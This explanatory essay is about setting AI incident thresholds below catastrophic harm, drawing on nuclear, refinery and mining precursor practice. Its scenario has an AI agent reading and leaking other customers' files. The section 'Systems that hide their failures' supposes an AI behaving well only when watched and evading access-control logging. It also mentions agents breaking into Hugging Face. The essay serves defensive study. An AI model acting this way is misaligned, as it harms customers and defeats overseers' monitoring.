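# Early-warning thresholds for AI incidents: how to set triggers below catastrophic harm

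## What is an early-warning threshold for a deployed AI system?

An early-warning threshold for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a level of some measured quantity at which someone has agreed to act, set below the harm they want to prevent. For a deployed system (one already in use), the quantity might be the number of times a safeguard was activated or the number of customers who complained. Public health, finance and nuclear safety have decades of experience with such rules, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. The AI field has much less, and the first thresholds AI companies published concerned what a model can do in tests, not what it has done in use.

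Suppose a company stores documents for several thousand small businesses and offers them an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own. The agent can open customers' files and reach the internet. While preparing a tax summary for a bakery, it requests a folder that belongs to a dentist. The company's access controls refuse the request and log it, an event called a blocked attempt.

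A month later an engineer sets a permission wrongly, and the same kind of request goes through. The agent reads the dentist's folder but doesn't use what it finds and finishes the bakery's summary, which makes this unauthorised access without loss. The next time, it copies a page of the dentist's payroll into the bakery's report, and the dentist pays a few thousand dollars for legal advice, which is a small loss. The damage is wide when the same fault affects every account and the agent posts files from thousands of customers to public web addresses before anyone stops it.

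### Hazards, near misses, precursors and incidents

There was a hazard even before the blocked attempt, because the agent could reach both private files and the open internet. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "AI hazard" for any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm through an AI system. A near miss is narrower, covering only events that could have caused harm but didn't because of a safeguard or luck. The blocked attempt was a near miss because a safeguard stopped it, and so was the unauthorised access, which only luck kept from becoming a leak.

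A precursor is an event or condition on a known path to a more serious harm, whether or not it causes harm itself. The dentist's small loss is a precursor of wide damage, but it isn't a near miss, because the dentist did lose money. The wrongly set permission is also a precursor, even on days when the agent requests nothing. Because the path must be known, a refused request in the log counts as a precursor of a leak only after someone has worked out how such a request could lead to one.

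Under the OECD's definition, an incident requires harm. Perset and Aranda list four kinds: injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. They class near misses as hazards. Psychological harm counts as harm to health and financial loss as harm to property, so the dentist's legal bill is enough to make the small loss an incident. Unauthorised access without loss is harder to classify. If the folder held personal data, the agent's reading of it may already have broken privacy law, and such a breach can count as harm on the OECD's list even when nobody loses money.

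The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures and misuse, uses a lower threshold. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. They write "alleged" because the editors record what published sources claim without ruling on each claim. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this condition. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard was built in. Since the guide treats tools, data and workflows as part of an AI system, along with the model, the document company's access controls probably count as built in, and the blocked attempt would then fall outside the database.

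| Step on the ladder | Plain term | Perset and Aranda for the OECD | Atherton and McGregor for the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempt | Near miss | Hazard | Usually outside the definition |
| Unauthorised access without loss | Near miss, unless the access itself broke the law | Hazard, or incident if it violated protected rights | Near harm if something outside the system prevented a leak |
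| Small loss | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| Wide damage | Incident, of high severity | Serious incident | Incident |

The choice of definition decides what data anyone collects. A blocked attempt leaves its trace in the company's own log, well before there is anything for a newspaper to report, and an archive of published harms will not contain it. Nor is the disagreement close to an end. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harm events and near misses, but records that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. A year later Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, still listed the boundary between a near miss and an incident as unsettled. They also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries run such systems as a matter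 of course. (The legal definitions of a reportable incident are mostly narrower again.)

A severity level is a step on an agreed scale of how bad an event is, and the scale can start below actual harm. Health PEI's *What is a Harmful/No Harm Incident?* (2025), a guide from a Canadian provincial health service, gives level 1 to near misses that never reached the patient, such as a wet floor with no caution sign that staff notice on their rounds and put right. An AI event may need two grades, one for what happened and one for what could have happened. Gomez and colleagues tried out a five-level scale on ten AI cases. One case, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, scored 2 to 3 for realised harm but would have scored 4 to 5 if someone had exploited it. A company that grades only realised harm will put every blocked attempt at the bottom of the scale, including those that could have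 caused serious harm.

### Compute, capability, risk and incident thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold by what they measure. A training compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Training compute is easy to measure, and Koessler and colleagues recommend it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It is no use for monitoring a deployed system, because it doesn't change with what the system does. The document company's agent, for example, had the same training compute on the day of the blocked attempt as on the day of the leak.

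Capability thresholds are tied more directly to danger. They specify abilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safety measures. By testing for such abilities, the document company could learn whether its agent is able to find and exploit a flaw in the access controls, but not whether the agent is doing so this week or whether an engineer has set a permission wrongly. More generally, Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on factors outside the model, including how many malicious people have access to it and how well society has prepared.

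A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a set number of percentage points. A risk threshold can in principle cover everything that matters, including what happens after release, but Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable. They advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly as a guide in setting capability thresholds. An estimate made before release also stays the same until someone revises it. Koessler and colleagues suggest using near misses and small-scale harms, among other data, to identify dangerous capabilities.

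An incident threshold is a trigger based on events observed in testing or use. It could detect the refused request, or the first request that should have been refused and was not. It misses any danger that has produced no events yet, or whose events nobody logs. For example, the document company's access log would not show whether the agent's underlying model could guide a novice through making a weapon. A capability test is better at detecting that kind of danger, so a company that monitors incidents still needs one.

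In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists in autumn 2024. They found general agreement that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and that not all of them should be based on properties of the model. This is weaker support for thresholds than it sounds, because the survey didn't include a direct question about whether thresholds were the right tool, and Schuett and colleagues concede that the questions may have implied that they were.

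### What a threshold consists of

The document company might adopt this rule: if the access controls refuse more than 20 requests for another customer's files in one day, the security engineer on duty suspends the agent's access to files within an hour, and only the head of security may restore it. The figures are invented, but the rule has the four parts an early-warning threshold needs: a quantity (refused requests per day), a level (20), a response (suspension) and a person bound to respond.

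The quantity is hard to define. Gomez and colleagues describe a chain in which triggers depend on definitions and definitions depend on data, so a gap early in the chain undermines everything after it. The company has to log refusals, then decide whether an agent that tries the same folder fifty times has made one attempt or fifty. Sidhu and colleagues list this question as open for AI incidents generally. A fixed daily count that made sense at launch may also go off constantly a year later as use grows, even if the agent behaves no worse. Twenty refusals in 10,000 tasks is a rate of 0.2 per cent, while twenty in a million is 0.002 per cent. Sidhu and colleagues also cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. A threshold based only on automated alerts would have started from an incomplete count.

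The company wants a safety buffer, a deliberate gap between the trigger level and the point it considers unacceptable. A wider buffer leaves more time to act but causes more false alarms.

Without the response and the named person, a threshold is only a statistic. Suppose the security team sees the same count of refused requests, but with no rule attached. On Tuesday the count reaches 45. An engineer suspects a bug in the new release, a manager correctly observes that no data has leaked, and by Friday 45 looks normal, though nobody has been dishonest. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to decide after the fact that a risk was acceptable, and that fixing criteria beforehand makes this harder. They were writing about risk estimates, but the argument also applies to event counts.

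Experts also agree only partly on how a company should respond when a threshold is breached. Most participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues thought the company should disclose the breach publicly and inform the main stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else it should do. The survey defines a threshold as a predefined point above which further mitigations are "deemed necessary", without specifying who must carry them out.

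A response can be milder than suspension. Koessler and colleagues describe how organisations set several thresholds, each with its own consequence. For example, the document company could suspend the agent after a single request wrongly succeeds, and have an engineer review the logs after 20 refusals.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Refused requests are a leading indicator, which is a measure that changes before harm occurs. The number of customers whose files have leaked is a lagging indicator, which measures harm already done. The label depends on the harm in question, so the dentist's loss is a lagging indicator of small leaks but a leading indicator of a large one.

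Leading indicators are useful because they provide lead time, the interval between a trigger firing and the harm it warns of. An alarm on refused requests might give the document company a month, while an alarm on leaked files might give it only minutes if the fault is already spreading. But the earlier the warning sign a company measures, the harder the measurement is to interpret. Koessler and colleagues note that the likelihood of events that are only potentially harmful is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood of harm itself, but that the right level for a threshold is harder to choose. For example, most people have some view on how many leaked payrolls are too many, but hardly anyone has a view on how many refused requests are too many.

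Leading indicators can also improve for bad reasons. When the engineer set the permission wrongly, requests that the controls used to refuse began to succeed. The count of refusals would have fallen, which would have looked like progress to the security staff. The company would need a second measure, such as a daily count of the files the agent opened outside the account it was working for.

### How "tripwire" entered AI policy

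A tripwire is an early-warning threshold with a response that someone has committed to in advance, in the form "if we observe X, we do Y". In AI policy, the word first referred to capabilities. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, dates the first major discussion of the idea to late 2023, when AI companies began to publish policies that tied safety measures to what their models could do. He had helped develop the approach that year with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and he explained it to a wider public in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, the "tripwire capability", then protections Y will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not.

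This scheme already gave some early warning, though only from tests. Developers fear that a model could do something like guide a novice through building a weapon, but they mostly test it on easier tasks. A poor score is therefore good evidence that the model is still far from the dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer, so that the protections become due when tests suggest that the capability is near.

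Karnofsky deliberately excluded small incidents. He looked for capabilities with a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion. One reason was the burden of the protections, which can include holding back a useful product. Another was that society adapts. He argued that if AI made fraud easier, the early cases might lead banks to spend more on detecting it, which would prevent much of the later damage. In the Carnegie Endowment piece, he wrote that risks that build up over many smaller incidents may be best handled by "noticing and reacting", with less weight on precommitments.

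Other proposals gave events a larger role. In 2024 a group of researchers called for a blueprint that would match policy responses to conditions in society. The newsletter Transformer likened the idea to if-then commitments and quoted "specific demonstrated harms" as one such condition, alongside capabilities. That condition is close to an incident threshold, although it would be met only after harm had occurred.

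Karnofsky's point about adaptation is fair and may well be right for fraud, but his banks can adapt only because they already count their losses and employ people to respond when losses rise. The document company does neither for refused requests, and it can react to them in time only if someone there has decided beforehand how many should prompt a response.

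## Why act on small incidents instead of waiting for a large one?

The case for the document company acting on refused requests, rather than waiting until customers get hurt, has three premises: catastrophes are too rare to learn from, small incidents share causes with large ones, and acting early leaves time for the action to work. The first is mostly arithmetic. The second holds for some small incidents but not others, and safety specialists have argued over it for decades. Whether the third holds depends on the kind of harm.

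### Catastrophes are too rare to learn from

Suppose an AI agent has some small chance, p, of causing a catastrophe in any one deployment-year, meaning one system in use for one year. If the years are independent of each other, the chance that n deployment-years pass without a catastrophe is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A long clean record is therefore unlikely if p is large. To find the largest p that still fits the record, statisticians by convention set that chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

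(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line follows because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. If no events occur in n trials, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the risk is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced.

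To bound the risk at 1 in 1,000 per deployment-year, a company needs about 3,000 deployment-years without a catastrophe, which is 300 agents running for ten years. The agents would also have to stay much the same for the whole decade. A company that replaces the underlying model every year can't simply add the years together, because each new model may carry a different risk. The same rule gives looser limits for subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 deployment-years came from hospitals, the upper limit on the risk in hospitals is 3/60, or 1 in 20, per deployment-year. The true risk may be far below the 3/n limit, but the absence of catastrophes in those n years isn't enough evidence to establish that.

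A precursor 100 times as common as the catastrophe would occur once every ten deployment-years, so a company with 100 agents would normally see about ten a year. Suppose a software update doubles the rate of both precursors and catastrophes, and the company counts 20 precursors the following year. At the old rate, a count of 20 or more would occur by chance in only about one year in 300, so the company has good reason to suspect the update. The expected number of catastrophes has risen only from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, so a company that counted only catastrophes would need about a century to gather evidence as strong.

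The example assumes that the update doubled the rates of both precursors and catastrophes. If the two rates change independently, even a precise measurement of the precursor rate won't help the company estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

### Do small incidents share causes with large ones?

The belief that small incidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. In the 1960s Frank Bird analysed 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies and found 1 serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses. People usually draw these ratios as a triangle with the near misses at the base. Many safety managers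 concluded that shrinking the base would shrink the top in proportion.

*Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) calls this a myth. Manuele, a safety consultant, could not find Heinrich's original data, and neither could the people who wrote a later edition of Heinrich's book, so nobody can check the ratio. Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents between editions without saying why. In the first edition they all had the same cause, in the second they were "of the same kind", and by the third they also involved the same person. To show that the third version is implausible, Manuele applies it to a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth floor, and who would have ten chances in eleven of escaping injury by Heinrich's ratio.

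The top of Heinrich's triangle, "major injury", covered any case that went to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, which meant almost everything beyond first aid. His ratio was never about deaths, although safety managers have often presented it that way.

Manuele's better evidence comes from American insurance claims. Between 1999 and 2003, claims under $2,000 fell the most. Claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much, and claims above $50,000 about a fifth as much. These figures count against the idea that serious injuries fall in proportion to minor ones, but they don't show that the two are unconnected, because serious claims also fell and the cost of a claim is only a rough measure of how bad the injury was. Manuele also quotes a 2004 bulletin from the risk-management firm DNV, which found that companies that manage small incidents well have fewer of them, but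 their major accident rate stays the same or rises slightly.

The ratio also varies between settings. Britain's Health and Safety Executive counted 207 major injuries and 2,754 minor ones for each death in the mid-1990s, while a study of work in confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Some researchers still defend the triangle. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites statistical work that supports it and lists recent uses in railways, construction and the chemical industry.

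### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180 (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007). Workers restarting a processing unit had overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid flowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such overflow, which vented into the open air. About 7,600 gallons escaped in under two minutes, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. All the dead were in or near work trailers that stood too close to the unit.

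The Board found that BP's executives had relied too heavily on injury statistics to judge how safe their plants were. Managers tried to improve safety between 2002 and 2005, but they worked mostly on slips, trips, falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety, which concerns keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment, kept getting worse. Preventing falls does not make workers less likely to die when a tower overflows. The regulator had made a similar mistake. CBS News quoted the Board's finding that federal inspectors had concentrated on sites with high injury rates and paid less attention to rare catastrophic accidents.

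The refinery had already had many relevant small incidents. The same drum had released flammable vapour at least eight times, and the refinery had investigated only three of the releases. In almost every start-up since 2000, the tower had shown abnormally high liquid levels or pressures, or large swings in level, and BP had investigated none of them. People there also knew the site was dangerous. A safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". The Board asked the oil industry and the main union to agree on separate indicators for process safety, and refineries now use indicators of this kind.

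A single case can't show that the earlier releases predicted the explosion. The investigators searched the history of a refinery that had blown up, but didn't count the refineries that had similar releases and never exploded. A fairer test would follow many sites over time, including those that never had a disaster.

### What 27,000 mines show

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested whether the number of injuries and near misses at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next year. They used records from 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Their near misses were accidents that mines must report to the regulator even when nobody is hurt, such as fires and roof falls.

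Yorio and Moore expressed the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.08 means each additional event goes with 8 per cent higher odds of a death in the following year, and a ratio of 1 means no relationship. They also calculated the ratios after adjusting for hours worked and for the other types of event, because a big mine has more accidents of every kind simply by employing more people.

| Event in the previous year | Odds ratio, event type alone | Odds ratio after adjustment |
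|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury that needed medical treatment but cost no working days | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

After adjustment, the two mid-severity types of injury no longer predicted deaths, while near misses still did. A simple triangle would suggest the opposite, because near misses are at the bottom. Yorio and Moore offer an explanation they call speculative. About three quarters of the near misses were falls of roof or rock face, and a fall of rock that hits nobody can easily have the same cause as one that kills a miner, whereas a sprained wrist usually has a different cause.

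The study has weaknesses. Mines may not report everything. The adjustment also leaves out the type of mine, so part of the effect could reflect the greater danger of underground mines, where roofs can fall in, compared with sand pits. The increase is also small, at 2 per cent for each near miss. Yorio and Moore conclude that no fixed ratio exists, and that a mine which reduces its smaller incidents should expect fewer deaths, by "an unknown proportion".

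The study also grouped mines by the total number of working days lost to injury. After adjustment for hours worked, mines that lost between 1 and 16 days in a year were no more likely to have a death in the next year than mines that lost none, so the mildest injuries did not detectably help predict deaths. For mines that lost more than 100 days, the odds were 2.69 times as high as for mines that lost none.

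Research on serious injuries and fatalities has moved in the same direction. A white paper from the Campbell Institute, a workplace-safety body, finds the triangle flawed because near misses differ in how much harm they could have done. Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality*, a summary of that paper, advises companies to sort near misses by their potential for harm and deal with the worst first. Manuele makes a similar exception, accepting that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a source of high energy is present, such as a powered vehicle or a live electrical contact.

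A small event is a useful warning when it lies on the same causal path as the catastrophe, meaning the large harm would follow if one or two more things went wrong. A rock fall in an empty tunnel and a release from the drum at Texas City both meet this condition, but twisted ankles in the refinery car park do not, however many there are.

The document company can apply the same test to its own records. Its agent may misspell hundreds of names a month in tax summaries, and customers may complain about every one. Fixing the spelling would reduce complaints but not the risk of a leak. A refused request for a dentist's folder is on the path to a leak if access controls are the only safeguard keeping the agent out of the file. The wrongly set permission is further along that path because one safeguard has already failed.

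Applying this to AI is still reasoning by analogy. Nobody could repeat the mine study on AI systems today, because it relied on years of near-miss reports that a regulator had required every mine to file on the same form. A company choosing precursors for its agent has to justify them by how the system is built, and it should expect to get some of them wrong.

### How much time an early response buys

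Harm may keep growing while someone notices the alarm, decides that it is real, and finds and fixes the fault. Suppose that the number of leaked files at the document company doubles every day, and that the company needs five days from alarm to fix. The number grows 32-fold in that time, so an alarm at 10 leaked files means 320 by the time of the fix, while an alarm at 1,000 means 32,000.

Delay matters much less when a harm doesn't grow, and waiting has some merit because the company will know more next month. It may find that the refused requests came from a harmless bug. Waiting is also reasonable when the harm is easy to undo. The company can correct a wrong invoice and refund the difference, but it can't take back a payroll file that strangers have already copied. A company should be willing to act on weaker evidence when the harm can't be undone but the response can, such as suspending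 the agent for an afternoon.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares AI as a whole with COVID-19 and climate change, and argues that its consequences may be irreparable by the time they appear. This argument supports acting early only where the harm can't be repaired, and many AI harms can be, at least with money.

The time between a warning and a large incident may also shrink. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, leaving less time to adapt. It recommends that governments respond faster and keep emergency plans ready for several scenarios, including a loss of control over AI systems. Nobody knows whether progress will accelerate that much. But if an agency needs two years to write a rule, a six-month warning is of little use unless someone has already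 drafted the rule.

### When no warning comes

Some catastrophes may happen without a smaller incident to warn of them. If an AI model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, the outbreak could be the first event that anyone outside the laboratory notices. Manuele, who reviewed more than 1,700 incident reports, writes that many serious injuries were one-off events with complicated causes and few similar incidents on record. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on normal accident theory, which implies that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. If failures can combine in ways that no engineer has thought of, nobody can list all the precursors in advance.

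Incident counts can't detect every hazard, so a company also needs capability tests. The counts are still useful for the hazards they can detect. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* uses normal accident theory to argue for more monitoring after release, since checks before release won't catch everything. However, managers may come to treat a month with few incidents as evidence against hazards that the counts could never have detected.

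### Systems that hide their failures

A capable AI system might also conceal what it does. It could behave well when it can tell that someone is monitoring it, and badly at other times. It might learn that refused access requests attract attention, and look for a way around the access controls that leaves no refusal in the log. If it found one, the number of logged refusals would fall even though the danger had increased.

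The rule of three shows how much this matters. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns medical researchers that finding no harmful events doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and tells them to ask how thorough the search was. Suppose that monitoring catches only a fraction d of the events that occur. A clean record then limits the rate of *detected* events, which is p × d, to about 3/n, and the limit on the true risk becomes

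p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If monitoring catches every event, 3,000 deployment-years without a recorded event bound the risk at 1 in 1,000. If it catches one event in ten, the same record bounds the risk at 1 in 100. If the detection rate is unknown and could be close to zero, the record provides no bound.

Companies can improve d. They can keep the logs where the agent can't alter them, have people check a random sample of tasks in which nothing seemed to go wrong, and plant a tempting file to test whether the monitoring detects an agent opening it. They can also treat any attempt to tamper with a log as a serious precursor in itself. These measures work best on systems that aren't yet very good at concealment, which is a reason to set thresholds now, while failures are still fairly easy to see. They might not work at all against a system that could recognise every planted file, and a threshold based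 on incidents would then give false reassurance.

### The cost of overreacting

If a precursor is 100 times as common as the catastrophe, about 99 in every 100 precursors lead to no catastrophe. A company that withdrew its product after each one would hurt its customers, nearly always for no benefit, and its engineers would soon look for ways to avoid counting events. Karnofsky reserved his tripwires for very large harms partly for this reason.

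The risk of false alarms is a much stronger objection to expensive responses than to cheap ones. Having an engineer spend an hour reading logs after a cluster of refused requests costs the document company very little, even if 99 of 100 such reviews find nothing. The company can reserve suspension for cases where a request succeeds when it should have been refused.

Acting on small incidents also takes time that people could have spent on larger dangers. This drawback is easier to overlook because no product goes offline. Manuele argues that Heinrich's ratio leads companies to put their resources into frequent, minor accidents and neglect more serious ones. At Texas City, managers worked hard on small incidents, but they would have done better to investigate five more of the releases from the blowdown drum. A company that adds triggers without asking what larger harm each one is a precursor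 to could easily end up less safe.

### Will AI "warning shots" come, and will anyone heed them?

Writers on AI catastrophe use the term "warning shot" for a limited disaster or a visible failure that alerts people to a much larger danger. People often predict that AI will have its "Chernobyl moment", after which governments will cooperate and developers will put safety ahead of speed. If they are right, there is less need to set triggers for small events, because a medium-sized disaster will prompt action anyway.

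In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) doubts that the world can rely on warning shots from AI systems that seek power in ways their designers didn't intend. Other things equal, he would prefer warning shots to come early, because early failures are easier to control and leave researchers longer to work on the problem. But he expects fewer warning shots as systems become more capable, whether or not the systems have become safer. He also points out that even if a frightening failure put thousands of people to work on the technical problem, they might not be able to solve it in the time available.

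Events since then have weakened the idea that no warnings will come. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own. It is less clear whether people will heed such warnings, since they often take a near miss as proof that their safeguards work.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more formal reason for doubt. It models the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) as a game in which each developer compares what it gains by deploying first with what it gains by letting a rival deploy first. In the model, a disaster harms the developer equally in both cases, so the size of that harm doesn't affect whether the developer prefers to lead or follow. A warning shot that convinces everyone that a disaster would be worse than they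 had thought therefore leaves the race much as it was.

A warning shot could even speed up the AI race. If each developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a more frightening disaster gives each a stronger reason to finish first. On this account, a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough to make governments change the incentives, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

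The conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions, that the winner takes nearly everything and that a disaster hurts every developer equally, whoever caused it. These may fit a race to dominate the world economy or a catastrophe that spares nobody, but they don't fit the document company well, because it would lose customers to its competitors after a leak. Small incidents mostly hurt the company responsible, which gives it a selfish reason to respond that the model leaves out. The model is therefore a reason not to rely on one great shock to reform the whole industry, but it has much less bearing on whether a company should act on its own precursors.

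*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes preparing for a shock, without predicting one, by building the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work. These include ways to monitor the computing power that such work needs, and governments could use them if they ever decided to. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course of AI development. They favour an international halt, but accept that the political will for one may not exist yet.

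One can reject their forecast and still accept that preparation has to come first. A government might find the will to act within days of a disaster, but it could not train inspectors or learn to verify a shutdown of data centres that quickly. Similarly, the engineer on duty at the document company can suspend the agent at three in the morning only if someone has already given her the authority and shown her how.

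## How do nuclear plants, refineries and airlines set thresholds below an accident?

These industries first work out how an accident could happen and which safeguards, or barriers, should prevent it. When a barrier fails, someone has to report it, even if the next barrier holds and nobody gets hurt. Nuclear regulators go furthest by calculating how close each event came to an accident. Refineries sort events into tiers, and airlines record how far ordinary flights stray from set limits.

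### Event trees

Engineers draw the paths from a fault to an accident as an event tree, which splits at each barrier into one branch where the barrier works and one where it fails. In an example with invented figures, a petrol tank's inlet valve sticks open. An operator misses the high-level alarm 1 time in 10, an automatic shut-off fails 1 time in 100, and the wall around the tank fails to hold a spill 1 time in 10. Petrol reaches the surrounding land only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000.

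Now suppose that one night the valve sticks, the operator misses the alarm and the shut-off works. To judge how serious this was, analysts treat whatever failed as certain to fail and give whatever worked its usual chance of failing, even though it worked that night. The missed alarm counts as 1 instead of 1/10, so the chance of a spill becomes 1 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. This method lets a company measure a missed alarm and a cracked wall on the same scale and set thresholds on it.

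### How the NRC scores a precursor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, has scored events in this way for decades. An expert committee recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island.

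At nuclear plants, the harm to prevent is core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. If an event disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside electricity, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but wasn't needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A pump broken for three months therefore scores higher than one broken for a day.

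An event that scores 1 in a million or more is a precursor, and one that scores 1 in 1,000 or more is a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. For disturbances at a plant, the lower threshold rises to the plant's score for a complete loss of its normal cooling-water supply or of its steam condenser, if that score is above 1 in a million. Since 1988 this exception has excluded routine shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked, so the threshold partly reflects a decision about which events are worth an analyst's time.

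Few events get the full calculation. Contractors check roughly 100 to 200 event reports a year against a list of criteria, which includes the loss of a safety system and any shutdown with complications. They screen out about 85 per cent of all reports at this stage. The list also lets them keep any event that they judge, from experience, could have led to core damage, even if it matches no other category.

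The NRC has used zero significant precursors a year as a performance target. Its list has 12 in the 1980s, 3 in the 1990s and 1 between 2000 and mid-2024. It also includes an event from September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the core was damaged. The NRC scored the Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000, but the programme that produced the score didn't exist until after the Three Mile Island accident.

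### Davis-Besse in 2002

The one significant precursor since 2000 was also at Davis-Besse, and it involved no accident. In February 2002, inspectors found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant had been leaking, probably for six to eight years, and had corroded a cavity in the steel. Over about 16.5 square inches, only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the reactor's pressure.

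The plant's owner found two more faults that autumn. After a large leak, emergency pumps draw water from a sump at the bottom of the reactor building and send it back through the core. Loose insulation and flaking paint could have blocked the sump's intake, and debris in the water could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) treated the three faults together over one year. The most important path through its event tree had three steps:

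- The lid gives way and causes a large loss of coolant. The NRC put the chance at 0.03 in the year, against about 5 in a million for a sound reactor.
- The sump clogs, with a probability of 0.2.
- The operators fail to restore the flow, with a probability of 0.8.

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

The NRC's model, with less rounded inputs, gave 0.0044 for this path. Smaller breaks and other paths brought the total to 0.006, six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

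Several of these inputs came from expert judgement, and the NRC had no good way to put a formal error range on them, so it reran the calculation with different assumptions. The plausible results ranged from about 2 in 1,000 to about 3 in 100. All of them were above 1 in 1,000, so the classification was sound even though the estimate was imprecise.

On the NRC's central assumptions, the damaged lid alone raised the chance of core damage by about 6 in 10,000, the sump by about 1 in a million and the pumps by about 3 in a million. These separate scores add up to roughly 6 in 10,000, a tenth of the combined score. The faults were worse together because the weak lid made it much more likely that the plant would need the sump. The precursor programme therefore looks for equipment that was out of action at the same time, even when the causes were unrelated.

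The method is slow, which weakens it as an early warning. The NRC (2004) released a preliminary result two and a half years after the discovery, and the final analysis followed in January 2005. For urgent decisions the NRC uses a rougher assessment, which it expects within several days of an event.

Event-tree analysis also depends on someone recognising the fault. In 1999 workers at Davis-Besse had to clean deposits off the air coolers in the reactor building nine times, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. The deposits were a sign of the leak in the reactor lid, but an event tree could not have helped until someone made that connection. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's owner admitted that its staff had recognised each problem but "no collective significance was recognised".

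### Colour bands and the response to each

A score is fully a threshold only when someone has to act on it. In the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, inspectors look for faults that the operator should have foreseen and prevented and give each finding a colour. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2021) ties the colours to responses in a table called the action matrix.

| Colour | Increase in the probability of core damage | Response to a single finding |
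|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in a million | The operator corrects the fault, and ordinary inspections continue |
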